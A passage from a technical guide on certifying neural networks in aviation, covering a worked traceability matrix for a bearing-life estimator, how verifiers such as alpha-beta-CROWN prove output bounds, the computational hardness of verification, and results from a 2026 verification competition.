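4. Link the requirement to whatever checks it, either a property file for a verifier or a test suite. If a script generated the properties, record the script and its random seed.
5. Record the tool, its version, the verdict and the assumptions. "Timed out" is a verdict too, and it should not disappear from the table.
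6. Read the table backwards, from data and behaviour to requirements.

The details in step 5 can decide whether a property counts as violated. Suppose a requirement limits an output to 50, and a verifier reports a counterexample for which the standard software for running networks computes 49.99995. Earlier verification competitions allowed a tolerance on the limits, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe the new rule for the 2026 competition. The input must satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed software version, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but its result can't overturn another tool's proof. A matrix entry reading "violated" should therefore state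 the runtime version and the tolerance.

For data, the backward reading in step 6 is simple. An engineer takes any example, looks for its cell, and then looks for a requirement that covers the cell. Behaviour is harder because nobody has a list of everything a network does, so engineers have to search for behaviours, and a verifier can help. Cofer reports on an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. It found that the network always turned away from another aircraft when the two were dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Nobody had asked for this second behaviour, and comparing the network's weights with the requirements would not have revealed it.

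### A worked matrix for a bearing

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has published a network that suits this exercise. It uses sensor readings over a window of time to estimate remaining useful life, the time left before a part such as a bearing wears out. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with Collins, maintenance staff on the ground use the estimates. The benchmark appeared in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and was still in use at the 2026 competition. Kirov and Rollini's *Benchmark* (2024) lists the public materials, which are trained models in the standard ONNX file format, example property files, test data and the procedures that generate properties.

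The three convolutional networks slide small filters across the readings and differ in the number of filters and the size of the input. The robustness properties limit how much the estimate can change when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. The monotonicity properties concern shifts of 5% to 20% in the readings in one direction. Both kinds apply around points picked at random from the test data. The if-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

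The types of property and these percentages come from the benchmark. Everything else in the following tables is illustrative, including the limits in hours, the counts and the verdicts. Suppose the team divides the ODD by flight phase and bearing condition, and sorts 8,200 training windows into six cells:

| | Healthy | Worn | Near failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | K1: 4,100 | K2: 1,900 | K3: 400 |
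| Climb | K4: 1,100 | K5: 500 | K6: 0 |

The other 200 windows come from a ground test rig and don't fit any cell. All the rows for the network refer to dataset D4, learning configuration L12 and the model with hash 3f9a.

| Requirement | Cells | Training data | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: 95% of estimates are within 20 hours of the true life | K1–K6 | slices K1–K5 | test suite T1 |
| R2: changing two chosen inputs by up to 5% moves the estimate by at most 10 hours | K1–K6 | slices K1–K5 | 100 robustness files, seed 7 |
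| R3: raising a wear reading by 5% to 20% never raises the estimate | K2, K3, K5, K6 | slices K2, K3, K5 | 100 monotonicity files, seed 7 |
| R4: if the wear readings are in the near-failure range, the estimate is at most 50 hours | K3, K6 | slice K3 | one if-then file |
| R5: if a sensor is silent, the system gives no estimate | outside all cells | none (ordinary code) | unit test T2 |
| none | none | 200 test-rig windows | none |

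The results go in a second table with the same identifiers.

| Row | Tool | Verdict | Assumptions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | test script 2.1 | 96.2% of 2,000 test windows | test data resembles service; none from K6 | |
| R2 | verifier V 1.4 | 91 hold, 3 violated, 6 timed out | exact arithmetic; chosen points represent the cells | |
| R3 | verifier V 1.4 | 97 hold, 3 timed out | as for R2 | |
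| R4 | verifier V 1.4 | holds | exact arithmetic; range is right for both flight phases | |
| R5 | unit-test tool 5.0 | passes | silent sensors give the expected signal | |

The last column stays empty until the team has decided what kind of evidence each row needs. An assessor can find several problems even without it. R1 passes, but 76 of the 2,000 estimates were off by more than 20 hours. If the test data has the same mix as the training data, about 100 of the test windows come from bearings near failure, and all 76 bad estimates could be among them. The network could then meet R1 while misjudging three quarters of the bearings that most need attention.

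R2 fails, and the 91 properties that hold don't make it 91% true. The team has to change the network or the requirement.

R3 covers every bearing in four cells, while the 100 files cover only the regions around 100 points. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) make the same reduction from a general requirement to properties at test points, and leave a bound on the resulting error to future work. The reduction is reasonable, but R3 doesn't follow from the 100 results, so the assumption has its own entry.

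R4 extends to cell K6, for which the team has no data. A verifier needs only the ranges, so it can cover bearing failures during a climb even though nobody has recorded one. But only data can show whether the near-failure range is right for a climb.

For the last row, the team must either add a cell for test-rig data and explain why that data helps, or remove the 200 windows and retrain. The matrix also falls short of the FAA's list, because no row requires the estimator to report its confidence.

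### How a full matrix can mislead

R1 links to every slice of data, which is the problem the domain coverage model was meant to fix. Splitting R1 into one requirement per cell would replace the 96.2% figure with separate results, and the empty cell K6 would appear as a requirement with no test.

A link can also be correct without showing that the evidence is adequate. If the 400 windows in K3 come from two bearings, the data cover only two bearing failures, with about 200 windows of each. Zietsman points out that DO-178C separates the presence of evidence from its adequacy, and a matrix needs to do the same. The traceability table in the lane-keeping case study had a column for the justification of each link. For K3, that column should give the number of bearings and explain why it is enough.

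People also tend to mistake coverage of the cells for coverage of behaviour. Filling K6 would show that the team had collected data on failures during a climb, but not what the network does between the recorded windows. Robustness properties extend the coverage a little, but less than their number suggests. Each one varies at most 16 inputs and holds the others fixed, so if the network has more than 16 inputs, any finite number of these properties together cover zero volume in the full input space.

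Finally, retraining can make links stale. In ordinary software, engineers who edit one function can look up the requirements linked to it and repeat only those tests. Retraining a network can change every weight. If the team adds 50 windows to K3 and retrains, the results for cruising with a healthy bearing also go out of date, and R5 is the only row certain to remain valid. A script can find the stale rows by comparing the hash in each row with that of the deployed model. Methods for reusing old proofs on a retrained network can reduce the work.

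Hashes don't detect changes outside the files, however. If the airline switches bearing suppliers, the files stay the same but the data no longer describes the bearings in service. The vehicle-recognition system in the case study by Sridhar and colleagues encountered vehicles and conditions that its dataset did not represent. The team kept the model and dataset under version control but had no structured process for updates after certification. Zietsman describes a rule in DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, under which a tool's approval lapses when the environment changes unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A matrix could apply this rule to its assumptions column, with a named person and a review date for each entry.

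### Is it only bookkeeping?

The computer-safety conference SAFECOMP rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and the two researchers printed the reviews in an appendix. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its requirements, but praised the idea of tracing versions together with their scores.

The objection is right about the links. If the team trains the estimator twice with different random seeds, the matrix will list the same cells, data and architecture for both networks, and only the verdicts can distinguish them. One network may satisfy R4 while the other breaks it. Even complete lineage is therefore not evidence about behaviour without results, and the FAA is right to ask about the deployed model.

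But the results are hard to judge without the links. A test report for the bearing estimator could state that 96.2% of estimates were within 20 hours, but only the matrix showed that no data existed for failures during a climb, that 200 windows had no stated purpose, and that nine property files had timed out. The team can work out what to do next from each of these findings. The record also helps after an incident, when investigators need to know which data the network in the aircraft was trained on.

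In ordinary software, a second engineer can read the code against a low-level requirement and judge whether it does what it should. No engineer can read a set of weights against a dataset in that way, so the assurance argument has to rely more on the verdicts than it would for code.

How much this matters depends on the level. At level D, the FAA has agreed with Collins on a method of compliance for a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. Cofer has proposed that networks with a few simple sensor inputs could qualify even at level A, if formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data can rule out unintended behaviour. Regulators and industry have not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA will not initially accept learned components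 at those levels.

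## How a verifier proves a property of a network

In the bearing example, the verifier's runs ended in three ways: the property held, the verifier found a violation, or time ran out. Most leading tools reach these results in a similar way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for one of the best-known verifiers, usually written α,β-CROWN.

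1. **Attack.** The tool searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.
2. **Bound.** The tool computes a limit that the output can't exceed anywhere in the input set. If that limit is good enough, the property is proved.
3. **Split.** If the limit is too loose, the tool divides the problem into cases, then bounds and attacks each one. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample or used up its time.

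A network with one input and two ReLU units is small enough to take through all of this by hand:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5)
- y = h₁ − h₂

The property is that y ≤ 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1. It holds because y is 0 up to x = −0.5, falls to −0.5 at x = 0 and stays there. A real network has far too many straight pieces to inspect this way, so the verifier has to prove the property without checking them all.

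### The attack

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from many inputs, computes a small change to each that would bring the output closer to a violation, applies it, and moves any input that leaves the permitted set back into it.

Here the attack changes x to raise y. From x = −0.2, where the slope is −1, it moves left until it passes −0.5 and y reaches 0. From x = 0.5, it never moves, because the graph is flat there at y = −0.5. Flat stretches like this are one reason to use many starting points.

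The highest value the attack found is 0, so it found no counterexample, but the true maximum must be at least 0.

### Bounding the output

Interval bounds take the least computation. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1.5. The upper bound on y is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, well above 0.1.

This bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x ≤ −0.5. Interval bounds don't record that both units depend on the same x, and the error grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals in place of linear bounds for some intermediate layers in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The output bounds changed by up to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six layers.

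Linear bounds keep x in the formula. The graph of h₁ lies below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Because y subtracts h₂, we need a line below h₂, and a(x + 0.5) will do for any slope a from 0 to 1. Together they give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a(x + 0.5) = (0.5 − a)x + 0.5 − 0.5a

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one end of the range.

| Slope a | Upper bound on y at each x | Largest value for x in [−1, 1] |
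|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5x | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A slope of 0.5 gives the smallest maximum, 0.25, because the maximum is 1 − 1.5a for slopes a below 0.5 and 0.5a for slopes above it. The property is still unproved, but the gap is much smaller.

The same method works for any ReLU unit. Suppose the input z to a unit lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. The verifier needs no approximation in either case. If l < 0 < u, the unit is called unstable, and its output satisfies three inequalities:

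- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph, the three inequalities enclose a triangle, so this is called the triangle relaxation. A relaxation replaces the exact function with a larger region that is easier to calculate with. A linear-programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can use all three inequalities at once. CROWN, which needs less computation, uses the upper line and a single lower line αz, with α between 0 and 1.

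CROWN works backwards from the output. For an upper bound, it replaces each unit with a positive coefficient with its upper line and each unit with a negative coefficient with its lower line. It then substitutes the weights of the previous layer and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as one gradient computation. CROWN finds the limits l and u for each hidden unit by the same procedure, treating that unit as the output.

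An earlier method, DeepPoly, sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb (*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, 2026). In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust the slopes by gradient steps to make the final bound as tight as possible, a method now called α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping the adjustment early can loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

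In the example, a linear-programming solver using both full triangles also gets 0.25. It reaches that value at x = −0.5 with h₁ = 0.25 and h₂ = 0. This point lies inside both triangles, but it isn't a counterexample because the real network has h₁ = 0 at x = −0.5. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can do better than the solver because changing slopes in early layers also tightens l and u for later layers, while the solver uses fixed values of l and u.

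### Splitting into cases

Splitting on the sign of x finishes the proof.

- If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x. Since x + 0.5 is positive, h₂ = x + 0.5, and y is exactly −0.5.
- If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, y is at most 0.

These cases cover every permitted x, so y ≤ 0 throughout and the property holds. This procedure is called branch and bound. Each split makes at least one unit linear, so after enough splits no approximation is left, but the number of cases can double each time.

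Verifiers can split either the range of an input or the state of a unit (on or off). In the example, both give the same split because the first unit switches on at x = 0. Splitting inputs suits networks with a few physical inputs, but for images, which have thousands of inputs, tools usually split units.

The choice of which unit to split matters. Suppose the verifier had split the second unit and was working on the case x + 0.5 ≥ 0. Then h₂ = x + 0.5, and the old upper line for h₁ gives y ≤ −0.5x. Over the full range, this bound reaches 0.5 at x = −1, which is outside the case, but plain CROWN cannot take that into account.

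Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound. In this case x + 0.5 is never negative, so for any β ≥ 0

y ≤ −0.5x + β(x + 0.5)

With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25 for every x. The tool tunes β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes, and any permitted value gives a valid bound. A bound of 0.25 still doesn't prove the case. But if the verifier also recomputes the range of x within the case, it gets −0.5 to 1, and the upper line for h₁ becomes 2(x + 0.5)/3. Then y ≤ −(x + 0.5)/3, which is never positive in that range. Wang and colleagues recompute such ranges for later layers, using splits made in earlier layers.

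The multipliers also handle cases that no input can satisfy. Suppose a verifier has split both units and reaches the case where x ≥ 0 and x + 0.5 < 0. No number satisfies both conditions, but a tool that doesn't use them to restrict x still sets h₁ = x and h₂ = 0 and gets a bound of 1, with nothing left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with plain linear bounds is incomplete for this reason, and their tool called a linear-programming solver when splitting could not settle a case. With a multiplier β on the second condition, the bound becomes y ≤ x − β(x + 0.5). Setting β = 1 gives y ≤ −0.5, which closes the case.

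Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on 100 properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour each. An older tool that bounded each case by linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and timed out on 36% of the properties. With the same rule for choosing splits, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and timed out on 6%, running on a graphics processor that can bound thousands of cases at once. A better rule for choosing splits reduced the time to 118 seconds and the timeouts to 3%.

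### Exact encodings and cutting planes

Another approach is to describe the network exactly and hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming adds a variable z₁ that is 1 when the first unit is on and 0 when it is off:

- h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ x
- h₁ ≤ u z₁
- h₁ ≤ x − l(1 − z₁)

Here l = −1 and u = 1. If z₁ = 0, these inequalities force h₁ to be 0, and if z₁ = 1, they force it to be x. Only unstable units need such a variable. The solver first lets z₁ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation again, and then splits the problem into the cases z₁ = 0 and z₁ = 1.

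This encoding is short, but *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) warns that its relaxation is often poor and depends heavily on l and u. Setting these to −10 and 10 for the first unit would keep the encoding exact but raise the initial bound on y from 0.25 to 4.75. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) therefore computes the limits with interval arithmetic first, and uses linear programming only where tighter limits could help.

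Integer-programming solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any behaviour of the real network. For instance, whenever the first unit is on, x is at least 0 and so h₂ is at least 0.5, which gives the cut h₂ ≥ 0.5z₁. Together with h₁ ≤ z₁, this cut gives y ≤ 0.5z₁. The other inequalities, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − z₁ and h₂ ≥ x + 0.5, give y ≤ 0.5 − z₁. These two limits allow the largest y when z₁ = 1/3, where both equal 1/6, so the bound falls from 0.25 to about 0.17 before any splitting.

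*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends bound propagation to use these inequalities, called cuts, which come from an integer-programming solver running in parallel. On one hard benchmark, the method verified twice as many properties as the best tool of the previous year. But for large networks, the solver may run out of time before it produces any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) derives cuts from cases the verifier has already proved. If the verifier has proved the case in which units 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on, so z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. That inequality can help everywhere else in the search, even in cases where the verifier has split neither unit.

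Satisfiability solvers look for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. To prove y ≤ 0.1, one uses a solver to search for an x that gives y > 0.1. The property is proved if the solver establishes that no such x exists. Albarghouthi explains that a standard solver may try every combination of units being on or off. The algorithm in *Reluplex* (2017) postpones these choices by letting a unit's input and output be inconsistent temporarily and repairing them later.

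In the example, the solver might start from x = 0, h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.5 and y = −0.5. To get y above 0.1, it raises h₁ to 0.7. The linear conditions now hold, but h₁ should be 0 when x is 0, so the solver raises x to 0.7. Then h₂ has to rise to 1.2, which brings y back to −0.5. When repairs cycle like this, the solver splits on the sign of x, finds that neither case has a solution, and reports that there is no counterexample.

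*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound in which the bounding step drops some of the conditions. Later work based on Reluplex includes *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for convolutional networks. NeuralSAT records combinations of unit states that have failed and skips them later, which is similar to how Zhou and colleagues use cuts. Exact encodings give definite answers and handle complicated logical conditions well, but they are slow on large networks. α,β-CROWN still uses integer programming for some small networks.

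### Following a set through the network

Set-based tools push the whole input set forward, layer by layer, and compare the resulting output set with the property. The tools PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a number of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number ε between −1 and 1. Weights and constants transform a zonotope exactly, but every unstable ReLU adds a new direction to cover the approximation error. With x = ε₁, the example becomes

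- h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- h₂ = 0.5625 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃
- y = −0.3125 − 0.25ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ − 0.1875ε₃

The zonotope gives an upper bound of 0.375 on y. This is much tighter than the interval bound because both units still share ε₁. It is looser than the best linear bound because a zonotope encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, which fixes the lower slope for h₂ at 0.75. However, one forward pass gives upper and lower limits for every output.

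Implementations can be looser than this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through a two-unit network whose true output range is 0 to 2 and gets a range of 0 to 3. Its error term is twice as wide as necessary, and the narrower one would give 0 to 2.5. Both zonotope ranges are sound, but only the narrower one would be enough to prove that the output never exceeds 2.7.

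Star sets, which NNV and nnenum use, add linear constraints on the ε values, so a tool can cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches. The example becomes three stars, covering x below −0.5, between −0.5 and 0, and above 0, which together give the exact output range of −0.5 to 0. This requires more linear programming, and the number of stars can double at each unstable unit. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, nnenum therefore starts with zonotopes and switches to the more precise sets only when it has to.

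### What to do with the answer

A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample, so many tools print "unsat" (unsatisfiable) when the property holds and "sat" when they find a violation.

When the verifier reports that a property is **proved**, an engineer should first check that the query was written correctly. If a typing error leaves the input set empty, every property is provable. A quick check is to submit a property known to be false. In the example, y ≤ −0.1 should produce a counterexample such as x = −1, where y = 0.

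The engineer also needs to know how the tool reached its answer. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, can print "unsat" after examining only sampled inputs and the most extreme outputs it could find. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", in a description quoted by Ladner and colleagues. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. In a traceability matrix, both kinds of result belong with the tests. Even a real proof applies to the verifier's model of the network, which can differ from the deployed network because of rounding or a bug in the tool.

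If the property is violated, the engineer runs the counterexample through the deployed software and then checks whether such an input can occur. If the input can't occur, perhaps because it combines a parked aircraft with a high airspeed, the input set was too wide, and the team can narrow it and record the reason. If it can occur, the network or the surrounding system has to change.

One counterexample doesn't show how much of the input set violates the property. NNV's exact mode can compute the full set of violating inputs, which for y ≤ −0.1 in the example is every x below −0.4. With other tools, an engineer can divide the input set and verify each part separately to find where the property holds.

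If the verifier had stopped before splitting, it would have returned **unknown**. The attack had reached 0 and the bound was 0.25, so the true maximum lay between them. The limit of 0.1 is also in that range, so these values didn't settle whether the maximum exceeded it. The network did satisfy the property, but the verifier hadn't yet proved it. Even a complete tool returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

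How much a verifier can prove depends on its method. Wang and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier on 200 images. For 47 of them, the network gave a wrong answer or changed its answer under attack. CROWN alone proved robustness for 2 of the other 153 and left 151 unknown, while β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 141 and left 12 unknown.

When a verifier returns "unknown", the engineer should compare its bound with the best value the attack found. If the bound only just misses the limit, more time may be enough. If the gap is wide, it makes more sense to split the input set by hand or try another tool. In König (2025), *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, three verifiers with default settings attempted 2,500 robustness queries on image classifiers. At least one verifier solved each of 2,364 queries, but only 1,048 were solved by all three.

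A bound looser than the required limit is still a proved result. In the example, the verifier proves y ≤ 0.25 even without a split, and a system designer may find that the rest of the system can tolerate 0.25, though the safety analysis has to support changing the limit. If nobody can justify the looser limit and no tool can prove or disprove the original one, the entry stays "unknown" and the requirement needs evidence from testing.

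## Why verification scales poorly, and what can be verified in 2026

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases a complete verifier must settle, so a network with n unstable ReLUs can require up to 2ⁿ cases. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, β-CROWN processed about 2,300 cases per second. The runway network in the FAA report has 32 hidden units. If all 32 were unstable, settling every case at that rate would take up to about three weeks, and ten more unstable units would raise this to about 60 years. The collision-avoidance networks that researchers use as a standard test have 300 hidden units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

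Verifiers usually check only a tiny fraction of these cases individually, because one good bound can settle a huge group of them at once. But no known method guarantees this for every network, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that such a method exists.

### Logic puzzles as neural networks

In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes very long. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most theorists doubt one exists.

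The argument starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turned each formula into a network with one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause is satisfied if its three terms add up to at least 1, where a variable contributes its input value and a negated variable contributes 1 minus that value.

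A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. To exclude them, the 2017 proof requires max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) to be at most ε, for a small ε. But every x from 0 to 1 meets this condition, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. With every input at 0.5, the terms in each clause add up to 1.5, so the construction would treat every formula as satisfiable, even a contradictory one. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version. Sälzer and Lange's own fix requires |x − ½| to equal ½, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

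They also proved that verification stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer. Take the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)". Their network for it computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1)

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so the network has eight. For inputs from 0 to 1, y is at most 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and both clauses hold, since an unsatisfied clause subtracts 1. The property "y stays below 1.5" is therefore false exactly when the formula has a solution. Here a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 is a counterexample. A verifier that was fast on every network of this kind would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

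The problem also remains NP-hard for networks with more layers in which every weight and constant is limited to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

The 2017 proof had another gap, in its argument that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they did not rule out that the counterexample might need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on and which are off, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. Their approach also shows that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

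When a property is violated, a counterexample is always a short certificate of the violation. No short certificate is known to exist for every property that holds, and a proof may have to list an enormous number of cases.

### The cost of each input

Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, at least if they are shallow. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. With n units, the lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 300 units that is 45,151 regions, and a verifier can check them all. Doubling the number of units only roughly quadruples the work.

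With n units and d inputs, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. A network with five inputs and 300 units can have about 20 billion regions, and doubling the units multiplies that by about 32. If the network has at least as many inputs as units, all 2³⁰⁰ patterns of on and off units can occur. For these shallow networks, the computation needed for verification therefore grows polynomially with the size of the network but exponentially with the number of inputs.

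*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any fixed number of layers, the number of inputs, d, has to appear in the exponent of n in the running time. Listing all the regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. The result rules out a running time such as 2ᵈ × n², which would still be slow for many inputs but would make large networks with few inputs quick to verify. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

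Depth increases the computation needed in the same way. A network with d inputs and k hidden layers of n units can have on the order of n^(kd) regions. For the collision-avoidance networks, with five inputs and six layers of 50 units, counting layer by layer gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 10⁹⁰ but still too many to list. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one input. Froese and colleagues also proved that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the difficulty in general.

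### Trained networks are easier than the worst case

If the assumptions behind these theorems are right, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks. An engineer can't tell from the theorems whether a particular trained network is one of them. The proofs use networks that encode logic puzzles, whereas real networks are trained for other purposes, and many of their units stay in one state over a small input set.

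When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. At the 2026 verification competition, the tool PyRAT proved each of the first 45 properties on the list in under three seconds, excluding start-up time, without having to examine anywhere near 10³⁸ regions.

One benchmark at the competition consisted of 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, with about 100 seconds for each. Formulas of this size are small for a dedicated 3-SAT solver, so the result is consistent with the theory, and it shows that NP-hard problems can be manageable at moderate sizes.

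The difficulty of verification also depends on how the network represents its function. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### How approximation errors build up

A verifier may have to consider many cases even when only a few can actually occur in the network, because its bounds are approximate and errors in early layers make the bounds on later layers worse.

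Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that outputs their sum and their difference. Both outputs lie between −2 and 2. The sum of the outputs is twice the first input, so it also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic treats the outputs as independent and gives −4 to 4. If we stack such layers, the interval bound doubles at every layer, while the true range doubles only at every second layer. The bound is 32 times too wide after 10 layers and about 1,000 times too wide after 20.

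Linear bounds are exact in this example because it has no ReLUs. With ReLUs, they become loose too. Suppose a unit's input actually lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so the unit is always on. If errors in earlier layers widen the computed range to −0.9 to 2.9, the verifier has to treat the unit as unstable, and its upper line then lies up to 0.69 above the true output. This widens the ranges in the next layer, so more units there appear unstable. Each unstable unit also adds to the number of cases the verifier may have to split.

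### The 2026 competition

The best measurements of what tools can do in practice come from the annual verification competition. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 benchmarks in the main track. These benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. The tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose one with a 24 GB graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose its time limits, which were supposed to add up to no more than six hours.

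A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 150, and "unknown" earned nothing. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total. Selected results were:

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
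| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 |

SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote as a baseline. It attacks the network, computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits. It still solved 46% of the instances, finding 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the gap also fits the theory that proving a property tends to take much more work than disproving one.

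### Why parameter counts mislead

The competition results show why the number of parameters (weights and constants) in the largest network a tool can handle is a poor, though common, measure of what can be verified.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
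| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| Convolutional classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

The image classifier VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property and only about three in five of the transformer properties. Some VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state, while others let the whole image change. The benchmark's description doesn't give the size of these changes, which matters as much as the number of inputs that vary.

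The lattice networks have only two inputs, and their structure allows special algorithms that are much faster than general ones. Their parameter counts are also inflated, because each network stacks several separate computations into one large network that ordinary tools can read, and many of its weights are zero.

The number of inputs is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In a benchmark for indoor robots, 5,376 image values vary, yet the winning tool solved 99 of 100 instances. The camera moves or turns by only a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, so each value changes little and few of the network's units can switch on or off.

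The operations in a network also affect how hard it is to verify. A transformer uses attention, which computes a weight for each part of the input from the input itself, then multiplies that weight by other values that also depend on the input. The result is no longer made of straight pieces, so the verifier needs additional approximations. The transformers in the benchmark have just two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The properties allow each colour value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file.

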